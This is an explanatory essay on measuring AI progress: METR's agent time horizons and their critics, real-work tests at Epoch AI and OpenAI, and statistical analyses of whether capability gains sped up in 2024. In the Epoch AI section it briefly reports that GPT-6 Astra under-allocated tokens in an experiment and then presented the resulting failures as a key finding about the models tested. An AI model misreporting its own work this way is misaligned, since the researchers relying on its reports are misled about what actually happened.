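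Kwa accepts that there is a good argument for faster-than-exponential growth, because an AI that could do everything a person can would have no upper limit on task length, so the horizon would have to reach infinity at some point. But he warns that there is little data on how strong this effect would be. In the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing the one parameter that controls the effect can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. Forecasts of this kind therefore start from a measured trend, but the value they use for the most important parameter is close to an impression.

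Gregory Lewis goes further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay. He argues that words like "exponential" are meaningful only on a scale where each step represents the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature, and that AI capability has no such scale. The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes illustrates his point. But his objection applies to claims about capability in general. Hours of human time are a sound unit, so the length of these tasks can have grown exponentially even if nobody knows how much smarter the models have become.

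### What the trend predicted

According to Kwa, agents' time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original study, faster than the 2.4-fold growth that a seven-month doubling time would have produced.

Some people expected even faster progress. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) revisited some of their arguments in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He had found these arguments reasonably compelling, and they might have meant an eight-hour horizon by that month. The best model's horizon was a little over two hours. He concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but hadn't included any very large jumps.

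Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, made the best-documented prediction. On 14 January 2026, the record was Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra predicted 24 hours, because the recent trend might have been faster, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

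Cotra abandoned the forecast in less than two months. Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally, but she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of 2026, though she doubted that her colleagues could build enough tasks of the right length to measure it.

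They did build longer tasks, and the result so far is between her two forecasts. If a working week is about 40 hours, the November figure is well above her January median and near her 80th percentile, but less than half of the 100 hours she expected in March. The year wasn't over, so her March guess could still prove right. But the November horizon comes from a different set of tasks, so it isn't a clean test of either forecast.

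The doubling times themselves can be tested in the same rough way. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, the horizon at the beginning of October 2026 should have been about:

- 16 hours, if it doubled every 196 days (the rate since 2019)
- 28 hours, if it doubled every 131 days (the rate since 2023)
- 61 hours, if it doubled every 89 days (the rate since 2024)

A horizon of about 40 hours would fall between the last two figures. The long-run rate gives a figure that is too low by a factor of 2.5, but both faster rates are consistent with the horizon, given its usual uncertainty of a factor of two. A single new data point can't show much more than this, but growth did keep up with the faster estimates after METR published them, which counts in favor of the trend.

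The original study's projection that agents would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in 2030 now looks much too slow, though Kwa still stood by it in January 2026. Reaching that horizon from 40 hours takes about two more doublings. At the old pace of seven months per doubling, agents would get there around the end of 2027, and at 3.6 months per doubling, in the middle of that year.

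By then the measure may not mean much. METR only counts a task as long if it can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra suspects that most projects lasting months are bundles of shorter tasks, which a team can divide among its members. If so, an agent that reliably handles two weeks of work might make progress on work of almost any size, given enough record-keeping and some other agents to manage the project. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a large project cleanly is itself a long task. One of her colleagues has suggested instead measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team of people would need. METR would then have to time whole teams, but so far it has managed to time individuals on only five of the 31 longest tasks in its January set.

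## Whether longer test tasks mean longer real work

A time horizon of 16 hours doesn't by itself show that an agent can do two days of anyone's job. The newsletter Natural 20's *The scariest chart in AI* took an early estimate of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 to mean that one session replaces nearly two full work days of expert labor. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace, but company heads have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments.

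Tests of real work suggest much shorter horizons. When OpenAI's researchers delegated tasks to agents in October 2026, the agents' success rate fell to 50% on tasks that would take a person roughly two hours, compared with about a working week on METR's tasks. Agents are also getting better at real work, but the published data cover too few dates to show reliably how fast.

### What METR says the number means

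METR's staff have tried to correct the common reading of its time-horizon graph. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, as saying that people read too much into it in several ways. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, defines the horizon as the amount of serial human labor (steps one person would do one after another) that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate, measured mostly on software and research tasks.

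Kwa adds that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks. Some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to notice. On METR's curve, with a slope of 0.6, a 16-hour agent has these horizons at higher success rates:

80% horizon = 16 hours × (1 ÷ 4)^(1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 1.6 hours

98% horizon = 16 hours × (1 ÷ 49)^(1 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 1.5 minutes

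The second figure is only an illustration, since a two-parameter curve can't describe rare failures well. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. METR had 228 tasks in total for most of 2026.

Doubling an agent's time horizon doesn't halve the human work, because when an agent needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

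The choice of tasks may also favor the agents. If a program can grade a task, developers can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning, and they do so extensively. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than those developers train on, which Kwa says is hard.

### Other kinds of work

In July 2025 METR applied its method to nine benchmarks from several fields. It found that horizons grew exponentially, but at different levels and rates. Doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months, with a median of about four months. Over a year, a horizon would grow 28-fold at the fastest rate and 1.6-fold at the slowest.

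The levels differed even more. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models had poor perception. If that gap still held, an agent with a 16-hour horizon in software would have one of 10 to 24 minutes on such tasks. Kwa also estimates Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

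The gap of 40 to 100 times between computer use and software is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use would reach the current software level in about two years. At 17 months per doubling, it would take seven and a half to nine and a half years. So the finding of exponential growth in other fields supports the general idea behind METR's chart, but one can't apply the software growth rate to other occupations.

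Even within software, length may be the wrong measure of difficulty. OpenAI found no correlation between a model's success rate and the price of the jobs in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming work, although a job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes. Kwa says he still doesn't know why. If longer jobs aren't harder for a model, there is no length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so a time horizon doesn't describe its ability.

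### Messier tasks and stricter grading

Real tasks often have unclear goals, limited resources, other people to deal with, or mistakes that can't be undone. METR's original study scored tasks that take a person at least a minute on 16 such "messiness" factors. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. But the study found that success rates had risen at a similar pace on both halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier one.

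The 30% figure is from March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, so it is badly out of date for current agents. The similar pace matters more because it suggests that messiness delays progress but doesn't stop it. However, all of these tasks had automatic grading, so even the messier half left out work whose quality only a person can judge.

In August 2025, METR compared automatic tests with human review on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but human reviewers found none of it ready to merge into the project. Typical problems were missing tests, inadequate documentation and poor code quality. In a later METR study, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

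These results show that the same work can have a respectable success rate under one grader and zero under another. A horizon calculated from the reviewers' verdicts on those 18 tasks would have been too short to measure. The agents may still have been useful, because code that isn't ready to merge can save a programmer time.

Agents can handle much longer tasks when the instructions are clear. In March 2026, when METR estimated the best model's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra thought that agents already had horizons of over 100 hours on certain extremely well-specified software tasks. Those tasks are more precisely specified than METR's, which are more precisely specified than most office work.

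### Witkin's case against the graph

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He thinks the results on the messier tasks should have been presented as the main result, but he considers the human completion times an even bigger problem.

METR recruited people to do the tasks mainly through its employees' professional networks. These people usually had little experience with the task. METR paid them by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so Witkin argues that most people still earned more by working slowly. He also estimates that nearly two-thirds of the tasks in the largest part of the original set carried some risk of contamination, because the tasks or their solutions were public.

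Witkin's best evidence is a comparison METR ran on some issues from its own software. The engineers who maintained the software finished them 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors did. If this ratio applied to the whole test, a 16-hour task would take someone who already knew the job between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours.

The ratio probably doesn't apply to the whole test, because METR designs its test tasks to need little background knowledge, while issues in an unfamiliar codebase need a lot. However, it is relevant to whether an agent could replace an employee. Most employees know their own codebase, clients or filing system, but an agent given the same task starts without most of that knowledge, as the contractors did.

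Readers of the article replied that the line's slope matters more than its height. An error that affects all tasks equally barely changes the slope, as ErnestScribbler later confirmed. Witkin had anticipated this reply and argues that the error doesn't affect all tasks equally, because experts may save much more time on long tasks than on short ones.

In an extreme case, experts might be no faster than the contractors on GPT-4's 3.5-minute tasks but ten times faster on Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute tasks. The doubling time between the two models would then rise from 151 days to about 308. Growth would still be exponential, but about half as fast.

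Another detail Witkin cites weakens his argument about the slope. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR's contractors spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The times for short tasks are therefore also too long, so the distortion varies less with task length than in the extreme example.

Another reader objected to Witkin's conclusion that the graph can't be saved, suggesting that critics should instead predict how far the trend will carry over to other work and test the prediction. For example, some critics had expected the exponential trend to be limited to software, and the comparison of nine benchmarks gave evidence against this. Testing such predictions seems the better approach. Witkin shows that METR's hours are a poor guide to employees' hours, but he doesn't explain why such a flawed test would show steady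 growth over several years if the models weren't improving.

### Tests of judgment

In one of the judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to rate. In another, models scored the quality of arguments, and did so less well than people. Newsroom America calls these arguments philosophical. However, in a September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used a test called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation and described its material as conceptual reasoning, which is somewhat broader.

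Accounts of the design task disagree. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

METR's rating for Opus 5.5 contradicts Faisal's version if it applies to the design task as a whole. The other two statements may both be true, since a competent design can still be of no use to researchers who already have better ones. Either way, the rating improved a good deal in a year. A reader who sees only "not one was useful" will miss that improvement, but "above the bar" alone may suggest that METR could hand the job over.

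METR (2026) similarly distinguished between kinds of task when assessing Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model in November. It called the model a substantial step above an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these standards on average. Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task.

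The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program that only checked whether the experiment had run and produced a report might well have passed the work.

A 65% score doesn't mean that AI can do 65% of the job, or that the rest would take only a third of the effort. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, the models were good at suggesting research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

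Epoch AI then repeated the test with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's composite index.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

The most useful data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how its researchers use agents. It estimates how often agents completed delegated tasks without anyone stepping in, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The first two rows below give figures for two months, taken from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

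| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last two rows come from fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's success rates, treating tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, respectively (the geometric mean of each range's endpoints). They are rough estimates, because two success rates are the minimum needed to fit the curve and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data.

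The success rate also depended heavily on the type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference. A single horizon for "research" averages very different kinds of work, so it would change if researchers delegated more checking and less coding.

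Two months earlier, the September installment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because an agent can complete some well-defined tasks lasting days and still fail most of the half-day tasks that people give it.

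### Naam's ratios of 33 and 41

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with company data. At an 80% success rate, Naam's extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's, which he takes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. His second comparison uses the best models available on September 1. There, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, and the ratios are 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google.

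The second set of ratios implies the company figures:

OpenAI: 26.7 hours ÷ 133 ≈ 12 minutes

Google: 26.7 hours ÷ 177 ≈ 9 minutes

If the first comparison uses the same company figures, its extrapolated horizons are about 6.6 and 6.2 hours. OpenAI's figure of 12 minutes is close to the 16 minutes calculated from its success rates on longer tasks, so Naam's starting point looks sound.

The extrapolated horizons are more doubtful. Naam gets them from an estimate that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's composite index, into task lengths, not from running the models on METR's tasks. But the ECI covers more than software. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. A conversion based on the overall score will therefore tend to overstate how long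 a software task this model can do.

METR's November results allow a rough check. They put the best models' 50% horizon at about a working week, or 40 hours. With a slope between 0.6 and 0.7, METR's formula gives an 80% horizon of 4 to 5.5 hours, which is close to Naam's first set of horizons but only about a fifth of 26.7 hours. The 80% horizon is 20 to 28 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, and the 50% horizon is about 18 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes. The ratios of 133 and 177 are therefore probably much too high, but a gap of around 20 times remains.

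METR's chart is wrong by a factor of 20 only if its hours and OpenAI's are the same kind, and they probably aren't. METR's hours are how long tasks take contractors who are new to them, while OpenAI's appear to be how long tasks take researchers who know the company's code. METR's maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. If OpenAI's researchers have a similar advantage, their 2 hours 13 minutes would correspond to between 11 and 40 contractor hours, which would explain most or all of the gap. This is speculative, because the ratio comes from a few issues at one organization, but both measurements could be right for the same agents.

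Impossible tasks also affect the comparison, an objection Naam lists among those he has received. Researchers may delegate a task that nobody could complete as described. If 15% of tasks were like this, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks (0.80 ÷ 0.85). On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, that cuts the 80% horizon to a tenth of its length, while the 50% horizon falls by only 45%. If 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%. Comparisons at 50% are therefore much less sensitive to impossible tasks.

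METR's chart is often read as showing the length of task an agent can reliably do in a company. Naam is right that a manager who reads it this way will be badly disappointed. He also concludes that the underlying trend is wrong, but a gap between test and real-world performance is not enough to show that. It depends on how quickly real-world performance is improving.

### How fast performance on real work is improving

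Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. The calculated figures also grew slowly, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, a doubling time of about 19 months.

The results are quite different at lower success rates. OpenAI's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours in October (35%) than they had on tasks of two to four hours in March (23%). The length of task they could do at roughly that success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, and this comparison doesn't require fitting a curve. The calculated 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than METR's recent estimates of 3.6 to 4.3 months. Assuming the October slope for both months would shorten the doubling time to about three months.

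So agents may have become much better at hard tasks without becoming much more reliable on easy ones. A fixed share of impossible or badly described tasks would produce the same pattern, because it would keep the 80% horizon low no matter how good the agents became.

The choice of tasks could also distort the slope. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. But people may also give agents harder tasks as their trust grows, in which case the success rate would understate the improvement.

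The other tests provide even less of a time series. METR's design ratings went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal ratings. In February, Epoch AI tried to automate one researcher's job and failed on every task. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, and Epoch AI had partly automated that step.

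Epoch AI then removed the chart task from its test. This makes sense for a test meant to find what models still can't do, but it hides progress. If a test drops each task once models master it, only failures remain, and the claim that no model meets the employee standard could stay true for years while AI takes over more of the work. To measure a trend, Epoch AI would need to keep reporting the tasks that models have passed, and OpenAI would need to follow a fixed sample of tasks that researchers chose before seeing which ones agents could do. But Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November update, expects trends to remain difficult to establish on tasks where the answers are a matter of judgment.

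## The claim that progress sped up in 2024

In late 2024 and 2025, some people who followed AI closely thought progress was stalling, and others thought it was accelerating. Both views began as impressions, but a series of dated measurements now supports the second.

The main evidence is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's composite index. Its record score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Scores in mathematics and programming very probably started rising faster around then, but the date and size of the change are much less certain. There is little evidence on whether progress sped up in work that a program can't check.

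### The wall and the acceleration

In November 2024, several news organizations reported that the leading developers were getting disappointing results from their newest models. The Information described Orion, an unreleased OpenAI model, as a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever as saying that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. These reports relied mostly on what people in the industry said and included no scores that outsiders could check.

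There was slightly more evidence that progress sped up in 2024 than that it slowed down. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. In March 2025, METR reported in its original study of agent task length that the doubling time might have shortened from seven months to four in 2024. That was a measurement, but it covered only about a year of new models.

Later scores suggest that both sides were partly right. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scores 138 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The reasoning model o1, released ten weeks earlier, scores 143. Returns from pre-training alone may well have been disappointing, but by then reasoning models were setting the records.

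Talk of AI progress hitting a wall returned when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in a passage quoted in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, notes that many people found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By its estimates, the later step was possibly twice as large. It suggests that the many models OpenAI released in between may have made the change less noticeable, or that the estimates for the oldest models are unreliable.

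GPT-5 scored only about 2.5 points above the previous record, which o3-pro had set two months earlier. At 14 points a year, the expected gain over that time was about 2.2 points. GPT-5 was therefore in line with an already fast trend, and anyone who had expected an advance on the scale of GPT-4 was bound to be disappointed.

### How the index compares models that took different tests

The index gives every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

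expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an index score of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

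Suppose model A was run only on an old test, model C only on a new one, and model B on both. Suppose also that both tests have a slope of 0.1. A scores 50% on the old test and B scores 88%, which puts B 20 points above A. B scores 50% on the new test and C scores 73%, which puts C 10 points above B. C is therefore 30 points above A, although they were never run on the same test.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for the values that best fit all the scores. The original version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. By late 2026 the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the upward trend comes from the scores.

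Shifting or stretching all the capabilities and difficulties together leaves the equation's predictions unchanged, so the equation doesn't fix the zero point or the size of a unit. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about needn't grow at the same rate. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. A model's score can change after its release, because each new result slightly alters the whole fit.

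### Fitting a line with a bend in it

For its break analysis, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and kept only the models that had set a record when they came out. This left 17 points from an original 149 models. It then fitted a line that can change slope once:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

Here t is the date and T is the date of the break. The score rises by b points a year before the break and by b + c afterwards, and the two parts must meet at T. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible break dates, leaving out those near the ends of the series, and kept the one with the smallest total squared error.

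The best-fitting date for a change in slope was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after, a 1.85-fold increase. Epoch AI used two standard measures, AIC and BIC, to check whether the better fit justified the extra complexity. Both fall as the fit improves and rise with each added parameter, so lower values are better.

| | Single straight line | Line with one break |
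|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

The bent line does better on both measures, but searching for a break makes it look better than it should. A search through noisy data can easily find a bend produced by chance alone, as with the apparent slowdown in global warming.

Epoch AI counted the break date as one parameter. Counting it as three, to account for the search over possible dates, would give the bent line an AIC of 47.6, still slightly better than the straight line's, but a BIC of about 52.7, which is worse. So the comparison moderately supports a break, but a stricter penalty could favor the straight line.

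*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a similar search on simulated data in which progress never accelerated. The search falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. On the real data, it found a 1.95-fold speed-up in spring 2024, just short of the twofold threshold for a detection. The paper recommends treating such a result as a reason to investigate further.

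### How firmly the data fix the date and the size

Epoch AI also refitted the line to many resampled versions of the data. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. The date range is wide, but even the low end of the speed-up interval is an acceleration.

The same kind of analysis on METR's time horizons found a smaller speed-up of 40%, starting in October 2024. A separate forum analysis of METR's data estimated the date repeatedly, each time leaving out a random fifth of the record-setting models. Half of the estimates fell between late February and early May 2024, but the 5th percentile was the start of 2023 and the 95th was only mid-May 2024. The two analyses disagree by about half a year, and neither date can be very precise.

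The early part of the ECI series has little data, and Epoch AI advises caution with any estimate from before 2023. The first record is DeepMind's Gopher, at 104 points in December 2021, with an interval from 82 to 110. GPT-3.5 followed three months later, at 119. Growth from Gopher to GPT-4 Turbo, which came out a day after the estimated break, is about 10 points a year. Starting from GPT-3.5 instead, it is about 4. Both are well below the later rate of 15 points a year, so the acceleration appears with either starting point, but its size differs.

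A point close to the break also seems to be misdated. In the original data, Gemini 1.5 Pro has a score of 132 and a date of May 2024. In the Epoch AI data from September 2026, the May version scores only 127, and a version from late September scores 133. If the first analysis combined the later version's score with the May version's date, the error would have pulled the break somewhat earlier.

Epoch AI says its conclusions hold without the early models. It normally excludes models from before 2023 because so few have been tested on enough of the same benchmarks. A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* also objected to this exclusion, arguing that Epoch AI should show that a method meant to outlast individual benchmarks can connect old, saturated tests to new ones.

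### Reasoning models against the rest

In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, rather than looking for a date when progress sped up. With data up to 1 September 2026, it found that the record rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models and by 6 among other models. The line for reasoning models uses 13 record-setting models, and the line for other models uses 10, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

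Reasoning models also started higher, with their line already almost 5 points above the other one in September 2024. This may explain why the earlier analysis put the break in April, five months before the first reasoning model appeared. That analysis required the two parts of the line to meet, so it couldn't represent a sudden jump. If one extends the reasoning line backwards at 14 points a year, it meets the other line in February 2024, so a jump in September can look like a bend several months earlier.

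However, the figure of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4. Its score of 126.2 went almost unbeaten for a year, until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024. Over the next 12 months, the record for non-reasoning models rose by 11 points. Refitting the line without GPT-4 gives about 11 points a year instead of 6.

This makes the contrast with reasoning models much smaller, at 14 against 11. GPT-4 was an unusually large step, so the period after it looks slow, much as training compute seemed to stall after AlphaGo Zero. The smaller contrast also suggests reasoning models don't fully explain the speed-up, since ordinary models were improving quickly from early 2024. Epoch AI notes that the division isn't clean, because developers began using more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and longer written reasoning within a few months of each other.

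### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals better with the risk that a search for the best-fitting break will find one in noise. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. A break that only fits noise should make these predictions worse.

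The study ran this analysis on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built only from mathematics questions, and an index built from WeirdML. It found strong evidence of acceleration in the first three. In these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, and the reasoning line rose two to three times as fast. The main conclusions held with four ways of preparing the data, including one that kept more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

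On any single measure, though, several smoothly steepening curves fit about as well as a switch to a new, steady pace in 2024. The data therefore can't show whether progress changed pace that year or has been speeding up gradually. The difference matters a good deal for forecasts, because a steady pace adds the same number of points each year, while a steepening curve adds more each year than the last.

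WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models taking this test get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. The series also includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could easily go undetected.

### Whether the tests changed instead of the models

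Benchmark designers generally aim for tests that can tell current models apart. In 2024 they produced many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, just as developers were training models in those skills. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that this could have created the apparent acceleration.

Suppose models improve at constant rates, by 10 points a year at reasoning and by 5 at everything else. If half the tests are about reasoning, the average score rises by 7.5 points a year. If that share grows to 80%, the average rises by 9 points a year. Progress seems to have sped up by a fifth, although only the mix of tests has changed. But even if every test were about reasoning, the average would rise by only 10 points a year. A changing mix could explain an increase from 8 to 15 points a year only if models had already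 been improving by about 15 points a year at reasoning and hardly at all at anything else.

Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, which fits the idea that the measure itself changed, but says this is far from conclusive. The slopes could have changed for other reasons, and the index may have accounted for the steeper slopes correctly. The mathematics index is some evidence against the objection that the measure changed, since it sped up without any shift from other subjects towards mathematics, although its newer questions may suit reasoning models better than its older ones.

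An obvious test would be to refit the index with only the older benchmarks. Lewis didn't try it, because the data would become so sparse that even a real acceleration might disappear.

Developers may publish only their best results, so Epoch AI also runs its own evaluations and uses independent leaderboards, which report scores including unflattering ones. It accepts that developers can train for particular benchmarks and that the index would then overrate their models. If such training became more common after 2024, it would also look like acceleration.

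### An arbitrary scale and a possible shared flaw

The even spacing of the index's points comes partly from the S-shaped curve in its equation, but other curves can fit the same scores. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% explained them as well as the S-curve did, with R² values of 0.868 and 0.864. If the scale could be freely adjusted, compressing it above about 127 points would remove the bend in 2024 without changing the order of any two models.

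Epoch AI holds that the absolute slope means nothing, but that a change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress. This seems reasonable as long as the scale treats models from before and after 2024 alike. Compressing the scale just where the bend occurs would be rather contrived without an independent reason. But the change in benchmarks might be such a reason, so this objection is hard to separate from the previous one.

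METR's series appears to provide partly independent support. At 5 index points per doubling, growth of 8.3 points a year corresponds to a doubling time of 7.2 months, and 15.5 points a year to 3.9 months. These are almost exactly the two rates in METR's original study, but part of the agreement comes from the conversion itself, which is based on comparing the same models on both measures.

Lewis suspects that the two series also share a flaw. METR's test combines very short tasks with longer ones that need many steps. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate rises by 5 percentage points on a one-step task and by 25 points, from 35% to 60%, on a ten-step task. Steady improvement would therefore raise scores faster once models reached the longer tasks, and the best models reached them around the time of the apparent break. METR's method fits a single curve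 to both sets of tasks, so it may not fully allow for this effect.

Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in the difficulty of METR's tasks, and the best models crossed it between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the speed-up in METR's series probably comes from its tasks. That doesn't explain the ECI's speed-up, but it means METR's series confirms that speed-up less strongly than the matching rates suggest.

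The three measures that show a speed-up consist largely of mathematics and programming tasks, where a program can check the answer and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### The record in late 2026

The trend for reasoning models was fitted to records up to June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. By mid-August, no model in Epoch AI's data had beaten that score, and the trend line was two points above it. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, very close to the line. Someone looking only at that summer's scores might have mistakenly concluded that progress had stalled again.

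In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say this is above what the trend before Astra would have predicted. The September line, extended to 12 November, gives 168, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that interval.

Scores rose 11.5 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about five months, or roughly 27 points a year, almost twice the trend rate. Anthropic has also reported an acceleration, but two models are far too few to establish a new slope. Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method. The September trend used bootstrap resampling, while the December documentation describes a Bayesian fit, which estimates a range of plausible values for every parameter at once. Scores far above the 150-point anchor could shift by a point or more between the two methods,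 so a proper test would have to refit the whole series with the new method and wait for several more records.

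## The claim that open models are closing the gap

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and sells access. The best-known comparison comes from Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025. On a public leaderboard called Chatbot Arena, the leading closed model was 8.04% ahead of the leading open one in January 2024, and only 1.70% ahead in February 2025. The AI Index concluded that the gap had nearly disappeared.

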